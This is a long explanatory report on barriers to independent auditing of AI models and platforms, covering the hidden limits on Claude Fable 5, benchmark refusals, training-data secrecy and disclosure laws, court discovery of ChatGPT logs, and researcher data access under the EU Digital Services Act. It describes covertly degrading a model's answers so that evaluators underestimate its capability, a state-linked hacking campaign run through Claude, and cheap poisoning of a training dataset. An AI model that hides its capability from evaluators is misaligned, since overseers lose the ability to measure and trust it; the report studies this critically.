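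There are few individual cases of AI companies suspending auditors' accounts. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of the AI agent OpenClaw, over "suspicious" activity. *Anthropic temporarily banned OpenClaw's creator from accessing Claude* (2026) reports that he got his account back within hours, after his complaint had spread widely on X. But Steinberger worked for OpenAI by then and was not auditing Claude. Marco Figueroa's case is closer because he tried to reveal o1's reasoning, but OpenAI only warned him.

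Neither case involves an auditor who lost an account because a company mistook the audit for copying. Such bans may happen without becoming public, and researchers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason not to complain. But the public evidence is a much better reason to fear such bans than to claim they are common. There is far better evidence that companies have refused evaluators' requests or given them a weaker model, and most of it concerns Claude Fable 5.

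### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. Anthropic said in the launch post that filters would screen for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, would answer those requests instead, and users would see when this happened.

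Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, its safety report on the model, described another safeguard. It applied to requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the software that trains a model across many machines or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less well. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, including Anthropic's statement that "These safeguards will not be visible to the user."

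Anthropic said it could do this by changing the prompt before the model read it, by adding a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction), or by using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. In the same passage, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at greater length in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic promised that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests."

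Hidden limits like these undermine outside tests because an evaluator has to infer a model's ability from its answers. If Fable 5 could solve 70 of 100 tasks about training language models but solved only 40 with the limits switched on, the evaluator would record 40 and couldn't tell that the model was capable of more. Repeating the test wouldn't help, since more attempts would only measure the limited performance more precisely. Checks for silent changes would probably miss the limits too, because those checks send the same harmless prompt each time and the limits applied only to certain requests.

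The error was also dangerous because it made the model look less capable than it was. Evaluators want to know whether a model can speed up AI research, because rapid progress could outrun efforts to keep AI safe. Anthropic itself assesses this before each major release. The hidden limits applied to the requests an outsider would use to measure this ability. The estimate of 0.03 percent would have reassured a typical customer, but an evaluator of AI research skills might have all their requests fall within that 0.03 percent.

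Criticism began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) collected some of it for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert called the secrecy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Critics also worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

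On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic backed down. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Users would now be able to see when a request that the filter linked to frontier model development was sent to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) also quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limits. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with few false positives.

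This argument has some merit, because a copier who receives a refusal learns which wording to avoid, while one who receives a mediocre answer may not notice anything wrong. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined the new filters, so the change had a downside for honest machine-learning researchers. But hackers can also probe a visible filter, and Anthropic had accepted that risk for cybersecurity in the same release. Lambert asked at the time why AI research didn't get a filter like the others, and within two days Anthropic had added one.

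People still disagree about the motive. In Section 1.5 of its revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it is concerned about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. It adds that it remains uncertain how severe this risk is, and that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. The company also cited national security to Fortune. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who wanted to prevent foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. Mowshowitz considers the motive legitimate even if it is partly competitive, but calls the secrecy a serious mistake. The motive doesn't matter to an auditor, because hidden limits spoil a test whatever the reason for them.

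The revised section describes only the visible safeguards. It replaces the 0.03 percent estimate with a statement that the filters should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. A changelog dated 11 June records that an earlier version described different safeguards, but readers who want the original wording have to rely on people who copied it, such as Willison. Section 7.6, on the model's welfare, keeps some detail about the first version, reporting that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. An outside tester who saw such failures without an explanation would naturally have blamed the model.

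### Testing the model with visible filters

Making the limits visible removed the worst problem, but independent evaluators still struggled to test Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the difficulties several of them had. Most of the refusals with a known cause came from the cybersecurity and biology filters, so they are only indirect evidence about filters against copying, but they show how differently a filter can affect evaluators and ordinary customers.

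Anthropic said at least one filter triggered in under 5 percent of sessions. In its own run of Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, 20.9 percent of attempts hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. The organisers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35 percent of tasks. Vals AI, which tests models for business use, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates use different units, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for the difference in units to explain it.

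Evaluators then had to decide how to count refusals. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, ranking it second. When refusals counted as failures, the score fell to 55.56 percent and the rank to 94th. The first score is useful for showing what a customer gets with the backup model switched on, and the second for showing what Fable 5 will answer by itself. Neither measures what Fable 5 could do if it answered everything, which someone assessing its dangers would need to know.

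Even a visible switch could be easy to miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had responded. Each answer from Anthropic's API now includes the name of the model that produced it. If the developer has turned on automatic fallback, the API can also keep a conversation on the backup model for about an hour after a refusal, so an evaluator running a long test has to check which model produced each reply.

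ARC Prize, a foundation that tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. It promises not to train on this data. ARC Prize keeps some of its questions secret and requires every company it tests to retain no data, because a model could score well from memory if the questions leaked into a training set. The foundation was guarding its own data for much the same reason as the AI companies, and it offered to publish results if it could run the tests without handing over the questions.

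Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 temporarily, then brought it back with an additional cybersecurity filter. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the model's score on Mercor's software engineering test had dropped by roughly 10 points since June, to 54.8 percent, because the new filter sent more harmless programming requests to Opus 4.8. Results on Mercor's tests of other professional work hardly changed. If Anthropic had hidden the filter, the model would have appeared to have become worse at programming.

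## Training sets and user conversations that AI labs keep private

An evaluator who gets past every filter still sees only a model's answers. Prompting a model does not give access to the training sets and user conversations that AI companies hold. Training sets can show where a model's faults come from, and the conversations are the main record of how people misuse AI.

### What a search of a training set can find

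Someone who can search a training set can check whether it contains a particular novel, a person's passport, benchmark questions or an illegal image. Outsiders can already do this with open datasets. In 2023 *The Atlantic* searched Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta had used to train its first Llama model, and let authors look up their names. Researchers who audited 0.1 percent of DataComp CommonPool, an open collection of images from the web, found passports, credit cards and birth certificates. But the public learned that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books only because authors sued the company, which agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion.

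Leaked benchmark questions inflate a model's score. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of unfamiliar questions, and its training set contains the answers to 200 of the 1,000 questions in a test. If it remembers all 200 and solves 480 of the other 800, it scores 68 percent. Outsiders can look for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty. Scale AI did so for school maths in 2024, and several models did worse on the new questions. Searching the training set would be much simpler, because it is hard to be sure that new questions are equally difficult, and membership inference needs token probabilities that many leading models no longer return.

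The clearest case for open training data is LAION-5B, a dataset that the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. It consists of about 5.85 billion captioned links to images on the web, rather than the images themselves. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on images from it. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used the dataset's safety scores to pick out suspicious links. He submitted them to PhotoDNA, a tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known child abuse images, so he didn't have to view the pictures. He also searched for images that resembled the matches. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks, including some by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, confirmed 1,008 of them.

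That is about one suspected entry in 1.8 million. Someone who checked a million random images would probably have found none, so a company could not have reassured the public by releasing a small sample. Openness also created a risk, because anyone could use the same links to find the images. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in 2024, released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed.

A closed training set leaves similar questions to the courts. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes an August 2026 lawsuit that accuses xAI of training Grok on abusive images the chatbot had generated. The claim is unproven, and outsiders can't examine Grok's training data as Thiel examined LAION-5B.

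### What companies publish, and why so little

OpenAI used to publish more about its training data. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed five sources, with each one's token count and share of the training mix, but not the contents of two of them, both collections of books. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

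System cards can run to more than a hundred pages but give the training data little space. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, lists public web data up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and text that Anthropic had generated itself. An auditor can't learn from this list how much of each Anthropic used or which websites the public data came from.

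Companies have reasonable grounds for some of this secrecy. Finding the right data sources and proportions takes many experiments, which a rival who knew the results could skip. A list of the websites used could also help an attacker. In 2023 a team led by Nicholas Carlini calculated that for $60 anyone could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of the images in an earlier LAION dataset.

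Secrecy also makes companies harder to sue. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice that the questions about training were hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. It considered the questions about the chatbot's answers admissible, because the chatbot had presumably used the articles to write them. Outsiders can read a chatbot's answers but have no way to search Gemini's training set. The Court does not have to follow the Advocate General's advice.

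### The disclosure laws

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data in public. The EU's AI Act requires a summary on a standard form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out. California's AB 2013 requires a summary that covers 12 topics, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

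| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Sources | large public datasets and the websites that supplied the most text or images | sources or owners of the datasets |
| Amount of data | one of three very broad ranges for each type of data | number of data points, with ranges and estimates allowed |
| List of individual works | not required | not required |
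| Penalty | up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | none in the law itself, though the state could sue under its law on unfair competition |
| Latest position | formal questions to more than 30 companies | in force while xAI appeals |

On the EU form, a developer must name the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies need to name only the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains. A developer that scraped ten million domains would name one million of them. Those would probably account for most of the text, but the owners of the other nine million wouldn't learn that their sites had been scraped unless the developer answered their questions, which the Commission recommends but doesn't require. A newspaper on the list would know that the developer had used its site, but not which articles.

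The Commission limited the form further to protect trade secrets. Developers have to disclose little about licensed data, can describe most private datasets from third parties in general terms, and don't have to say how much of the training data came from each source. So a developer that trained on LAION-5B would have to name it, and outsiders could then search the dataset. If the developer had instead scraped an equally flawed collection of its own, outsiders would see only a list of domains and a description of how the developer removed illegal content.

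The form also requires developers to name any other company's publicly available model whose outputs they trained on, so a lab that had distilled Claude would have to disclose it publicly. But a lab that was willing to open fraudulent accounts might also leave Claude off the form. The AI Office could easily miss a false answer, because it checks whether developers have filled in the form correctly, not whether particular works are in the training data.

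The largest companies were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Developers have until August 2027 to describe models released before August 2025, but many of the big companies had released newer models by the time of the search.

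Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on up to 242 points each. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, did best, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33 and 25 percent. In answer to the form's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The high scores don't show that large companies could easily do as well. The image company Bria, for example, reported using only licensed data, so it had little to disclose.

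The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. They included developers that had not published the form. If a company ignores the request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

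California's law applies to systems released since January 2022. OpenAI's summary under the law is about as informative as a system card. It covers all of OpenAI's systems together and lists only broad sources: public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It also dates the start of OpenAI's data collection to around 2018.

xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public." xAI also says that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what to collect. California answers that the law calls only for general facts about a product, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal.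 The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, supports the state. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains that it sees such laws as a way to break the companies' monopoly on information about their systems.

The dispute depends on how much detail California can demand. xAI has published a summary that names only broad groups of data. If that satisfies the law, xAI can comply without revealing much, but the public gains little. If the state can insist on more, xAI has more reason to fear helping its rivals. At a hearing before the Ninth Circuit appeals court on 18 November 2026, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

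In March, district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* points out that he found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule the law constitutional. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November.

Trade secrecy is a better argument against publishing all of a training set's sources and their proportions, which a rival would want, than against telling an illustrator whether the set contains a particular drawing. A yes or no would tell a rival almost nothing, but neither law requires a developer to give the illustrator an answer.

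### Three ways to learn from conversations

OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and Anthropic adopted a similar policy in 2025. Both companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep these records private, but users have a stronger reason to want them kept private. In a court brief, OpenAI (2025) mentioned people who use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, ask about their immigration status or manage their money. The records also include scammers' drafts and hackers' requests.

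Most of what the public knows about serious misuse comes from AI companies' own threat reports. Investigators at these companies read conversations from suspicious accounts, work out which accounts belong together, ban them and describe the case publicly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Victims might have noticed the break-ins, but only Anthropic could see the instructions the hackers had given Claude.

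Some security specialists complained that Anthropic had left out technical details, such as network addresses, that would let others check the account or look for the same attackers. Companies can reasonably hold some details back, because a criminal who learns how they detected one campaign can hide the next. But outsiders then have to trust the companies. Threat reports also can't show how common misuse is. If a company describes ten scams one year and twenty the next, scams may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. Cases the company missed don't appear, and it has little reason to publish the ones it handled badly.

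Clio, a system that Anthropic described in December 2024, measures patterns across many conversations without showing anyone the text. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title and description. Clio drops groups that are too small, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts writing spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless on its own.

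Clio's minimum group size protects privacy but also hides rare misuse. Suppose a group must include at least 500 users before Clio reports it, and 40 people ask for help making a dangerous virus. Clio would omit their requests or put them in a larger group with a harmless title, while thousands of spammers would show up clearly. Anthropic's safety staff can trace suspicious groups back to accounts, but readers of its published results can't. Outsiders also don't choose the questions and can't compare Claude's summaries with the original conversations.

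WildChat, released in 2024, gives outsiders about a million conversations between some 200,000 users and ChatGPT's models. Researchers led by Wenting Zhao collected them by offering free access to the models through their own website to people who agreed to let them publish the exchanges. More than 10 percent of the users' messages received a toxic rating from at least one of two automated filters. Anyone can read those messages, see whether the model went along with them and dispute the filters' ratings.

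That percentage is weak evidence about ChatGPT as a whole. The site required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to write sexual or abusive material anonymously. Professional criminals would be unlikely to choose a service that publishes what its users type, so WildChat probably misses most serious crime. The dataset is therefore more useful for studying what everyday misuse looks like than for estimating how common that misuse is.

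Consent didn't solve the privacy problem either. A later study found personal information in 48 percent of the WildChat conversations it examined where users asked for a translation, perhaps because people paste in whole letters and forms. Once the conversations were public, the nonprofit Ai2 used some of the GPT-4 ones to train its Tülu 3 models.

### What a court can force open

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training on its articles, and other news publishers later joined. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, a process called discovery. Discovery gave the publishers access to OpenAI's private training sets and user conversations.

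The publishers started with the training data. Their inspection depended on equipment that OpenAI set up and controlled, two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on which their lawyers and experts could search the data. By November 2024 they had spent over 150 hours searching. Then OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original file names and folders, so the publishers said they could no longer use it to show where their articles had gone into the models. The publishers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the publishers had requested.

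In July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for hiding evidence. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the *Daily News* who accuses the company of misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its training data and chat logs. The publishers also accuse it of deleting logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These are one side's allegations, but they show how hard it is to inspect data when its owner is also the main source of information about how well it can be searched.

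The dispute over user conversations took longer. In May 2024 the publishers asked for logs related to their articles. OpenAI replied that it stored old conversations in compressed form and could not search their text without decompressing them. The publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 they demanded all 20 million, while OpenAI wanted to hand over only those matching agreed search terms. The publishers estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations were relevant, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

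OpenAI's proposal to use search terms would have exposed far fewer people. But search terms can miss an article that ChatGPT has paraphrased, and they leave out unrelated conversations, which show how people ordinarily use the product. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that she considered them useful for judging the alleged copying, OpenAI's fair use defence and the damages. OpenAI appealed, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his view that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

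Wang relied on two safeguards. OpenAI had to remove identifying details from the conversations, a process she called "exhaustive", according to Law360. A protective order also restricted who could see them. Analytics Insight reports that it includes an "attorneys' eyes only" level, which generally limits material to a party's outside lawyers and approved experts. *Times* reporters who cover AI therefore can't simply read the logs their employer sought.

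OpenAI's privacy objection still has some merit. WildChat showed that people can describe themselves in ways that software doesn't recognise as identifying. Unlike WildChat's users, who had agreed to publication, ChatGPT's users had not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read their conversations. For part of 2025, OpenAI also had to keep conversations that users had deleted.

PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI argues that this makes copying very rare, but the company stores tens of billions of records. If the sample is typical, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 such instances. Readers can't fully check how the expert counted, because the public version of OpenAI's brief is redacted and the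 full one is sealed. The publishers also redacted the public version of their brief of the same date and filed the full one under seal, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

Some internal documents have become public. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes a message in which Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, called AI products an "existential threat" to publishers. Such messages show what executives thought, but they don't let anyone else search the training set or the conversations.

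The logs would also be valuable to people who study misuse, because the 20 million conversations probably include attempts at fraud, requests for malware and messages from people in crisis. But the publishers' lawyers obtained the logs to prove copyright infringement, and protective orders normally forbid using evidence for anything else. Lawyers who came across a scam would have no duty to study it and probably couldn't publish it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that the sample ends in November 2024 and leaves out business customers and API users, so it would miss recent misuse and most automated misuse.

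Few others could seek logs through the courts as the publishers did. The publishers waited 20 months from their first request to Stein's ruling, and the *Times* spent $10.8 million on its AI lawsuits in 2024 alone. A researcher who only suspects a problem has no legal claim that would start discovery. The case may not produce a public finding either. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at the start of November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether they could win without a trial. If the two sides settle, the evidence could stay sealed, and the publishers would not have to tell anyone else what they found.

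## Legal rights to data under the Digital Services Act and similar laws

Researchers in the EU can request a large platform's data without suing. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, obliges very large platforms and search engines to give data to outside researchers studying the harm these services may cause. "Very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the European Commission decides which services qualify. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox, bringing the total to 28, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

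### Public and non-public data

Article 40 of the DSA contains two rights. Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as posts and the number of likes, and has applied since 2023. Paragraph 4 covers data that only the company can see. Before the DSA, access to such data depended on what platforms chose to offer, as Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) points out. Researchers have been able to use paragraph 4 since October 2025, when the delegated act containing its detailed rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), came into force.

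| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraph 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | the company | the regulator in the EU country where the company is established |
| Who qualifies | researchers independent of commercial interests, with or without an institution | researchers at a research organisation who are independent of commercial interests |
| Purpose | studying systemic risks in the EU | studying those risks, or whether the company's measures against them work |
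| Examples | posts, comments, likes | what each user saw, removed posts, results of internal tests |

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public security, children and mental health. A newspaper's data team might have trouble using either route, because newspapers are usually businesses, not research organisations.

Under paragraph 4, researchers could get data that even the old free APIs never provided. The delegated act's examples include the posts individual users saw, the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations, and archives of moderated content. With these, a researcher could measure how much an algorithm amplified a post or check which posts moderators removed.

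### One application, step by step

Suppose a political scientist at a German university wants to know how many people in Germany saw false claims on Instagram about how to vote, and whether Instagram's warning labels reduced that number. Public posts don't show who saw them, so the researcher needs Instagram's internal records. Meta runs Instagram in Europe from Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides whether to approve the researcher's request for access.

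The researcher applies through the Commission's online portal. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that applicants must disclose who funds the project and promise to publish the results free of charge. They must also show why they need this data, for how long, and how they will keep it secure. Records of what people saw are personal data, so the researcher would probably have to write a privacy risk assessment too.

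The researcher can apply to the Irish regulator directly or through the German one, which makes a first assessment and forwards the application. The Irish regulator encourages the second option because it expects many applications. If it approves the project, the researcher becomes a vetted researcher for that project only. The Irish regulator then sends Meta a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the conditions, and the start and end dates of access. It also publishes a summary of the request.

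Meta can ask the regulator to change the request on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that supplying the data would create a significant weakness in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case, Meta has to propose an alternative.

For example, Meta might argue that the records would reveal how its algorithm ranks posts. The regulator must then consider whether Meta has supported this claim, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the access conditions already prevent it. Under the European Commission's delegated act, commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter conditions.

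If Meta disagrees with the regulator's decision, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator can decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails. Meta can also go to court at any point.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, longer if it gives reasons |
| Platform asks for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
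| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Mediation starts | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

If everyone uses all the time allowed, the process takes about 33 weeks, not counting extensions or court cases. That is acceptable for a study of last year's election, but too slow for exposing a bot network during a campaign. Paragraph 12 suits that work better because it covers real-time data where technically possible.

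The regulator also decides how the researcher receives the data. Meta might transmit it, or the researcher might have to use a secure processing environment, a computer system that lets people analyse data but not remove it. The system's operator gives each researcher a personal login, logs access, and has to provide enough computing power for the project. Meta must also supply the documentation needed to understand the data, and can't add its own limits on standard analysis tools.

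Either Meta or a third party could run this system. An auditor would have good reason to prefer a third party, because Meta could use the logs to work out what the auditor suspected.

### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in what the EU law journal eucrim describes as the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. Of this, €40 million concerned researchers' access to public data, and the rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate archive of advertisements.

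The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) was originally meant for distribution on a "need to know" basis. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published a partly redacted copy in January 2026 and called it a secret censorship decision. The Commission itself released the 181-page document in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

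*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes how X handled applications for data access. For the first five months after paragraph 12 took effect, X had no defined procedure and approved nobody. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 percent of applications. It mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. X repeatedly took more than a month to reply, but gave applicants two weeks to answer its own questions.

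X's reasons for rejecting applicants are better evidence of obstruction than its low acceptance rate, since many of the applications could have been poor. It turned away researchers because they had no institutional affiliation or lived outside the EU, though paragraph 12 requires neither affiliation nor EU residence. It also insisted that projects deal "directly and exclusively" with risks in the EU. This would have ruled out a study of election manipulation in several countries, even if the aim was to learn how the same people might target European voters.

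The Commission rejected all these requirements and decided that X's charges unlawfully restricted research. It also found that X can't use its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. These researchers don't need X's permission to start, but if X detects and blocks their scraper, they have to show that they qualify before they can continue.

X's owners have challenged the decision. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* (2026) lists three cases, brought by X and its holding company, by X.AI Holdings, and by Elon Musk. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) sets out the eight arguments in the X.AI Holdings case. Only the seventh concerns researchers. In it, the company alleges that the Commission read duties into paragraph 12 that aren't there. In three others, the company disputes that it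 is responsible for X, so it could win without affecting anyone's right to data. If the seventh argument succeeds, researchers could lose the rulings on cost and scraping, which also help them against other platforms.

X still has to comply in the meantime. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access, process applications faster and stop forbidding them to scrape. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan before an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had considered the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission accepted it anyway, after clarifying several points that X must follow.

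### What approved researchers receive

Approval doesn't guarantee researchers useful data. On 24 October 2025, the European Commission announced its provisional view that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that the Commission objected to burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

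Meta disputed the findings. TikTok told TechInformed that it had given almost 1,000 research teams access, a much better record than X's, though this doesn't show how complete the data they received was.

Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, measured gaps in the data that Instagram and TikTok provide to researchers. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German election, they recorded every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed showed to their test accounts, then tried to retrieve the same posts through the companies' official research tools.

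Meta's tool left out 49.35 percent of the Instagram posts because their accounts had too few followers. Between 17.7 and 23.3 percent of the TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they broke TikTok's rules, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. Auditors need such posts to judge a platform's moderation, even though the platform may be right to remove them from public view. Delays of up to four days also kept Instagram Stories, which disappear after 24 hours, from reaching researchers.

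The tools also removed much of the information attached to each post. TikTok's supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that the website sends to a user's browser, and Meta's supplied 100 of 236. Many of the missing fields recorded the platform's own decisions, such as moderation labels or a reduction in a post's reach. The missing data was hardly secret, since the platforms had already sent it to the browser. These counts depend on what the test accounts happened to see, so the share missing from ordinary users' feeds could differ.

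In its plan, X promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, and doesn't rule out technical measures that block scrapers. Bekavac and Palmieri therefore want X's auditor to compare the data X supplies with what users see. An audit that only checks whether X has an application form and a new contract would miss the kind of gaps they found at Meta and TikTok.

On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made legally binding the commitments Meta had offered in the case against it on reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions. The announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention researchers' access to data.

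### A slow start for vetted researchers

By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the delegated act came into force, regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Regulators had still not approved any application in September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which summarises a talk given that month by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute.

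By then the standard 80 working days had run out, or nearly run out, for all 49. The regulators may have rejected some or extended the deadline, and Weller said they go through several rounds of questions with applicants.

One report seems to contradict her. Less than two weeks earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not yet received any data, which would fit both accounts.

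After 18 months in a pilot programme with the Commission and national regulators, some researchers had warned in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) that significant barriers remained in practice. Applicants have to describe data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues to help them, but Weller called these superficial. A study that compares several platforms needs a separate application for each.

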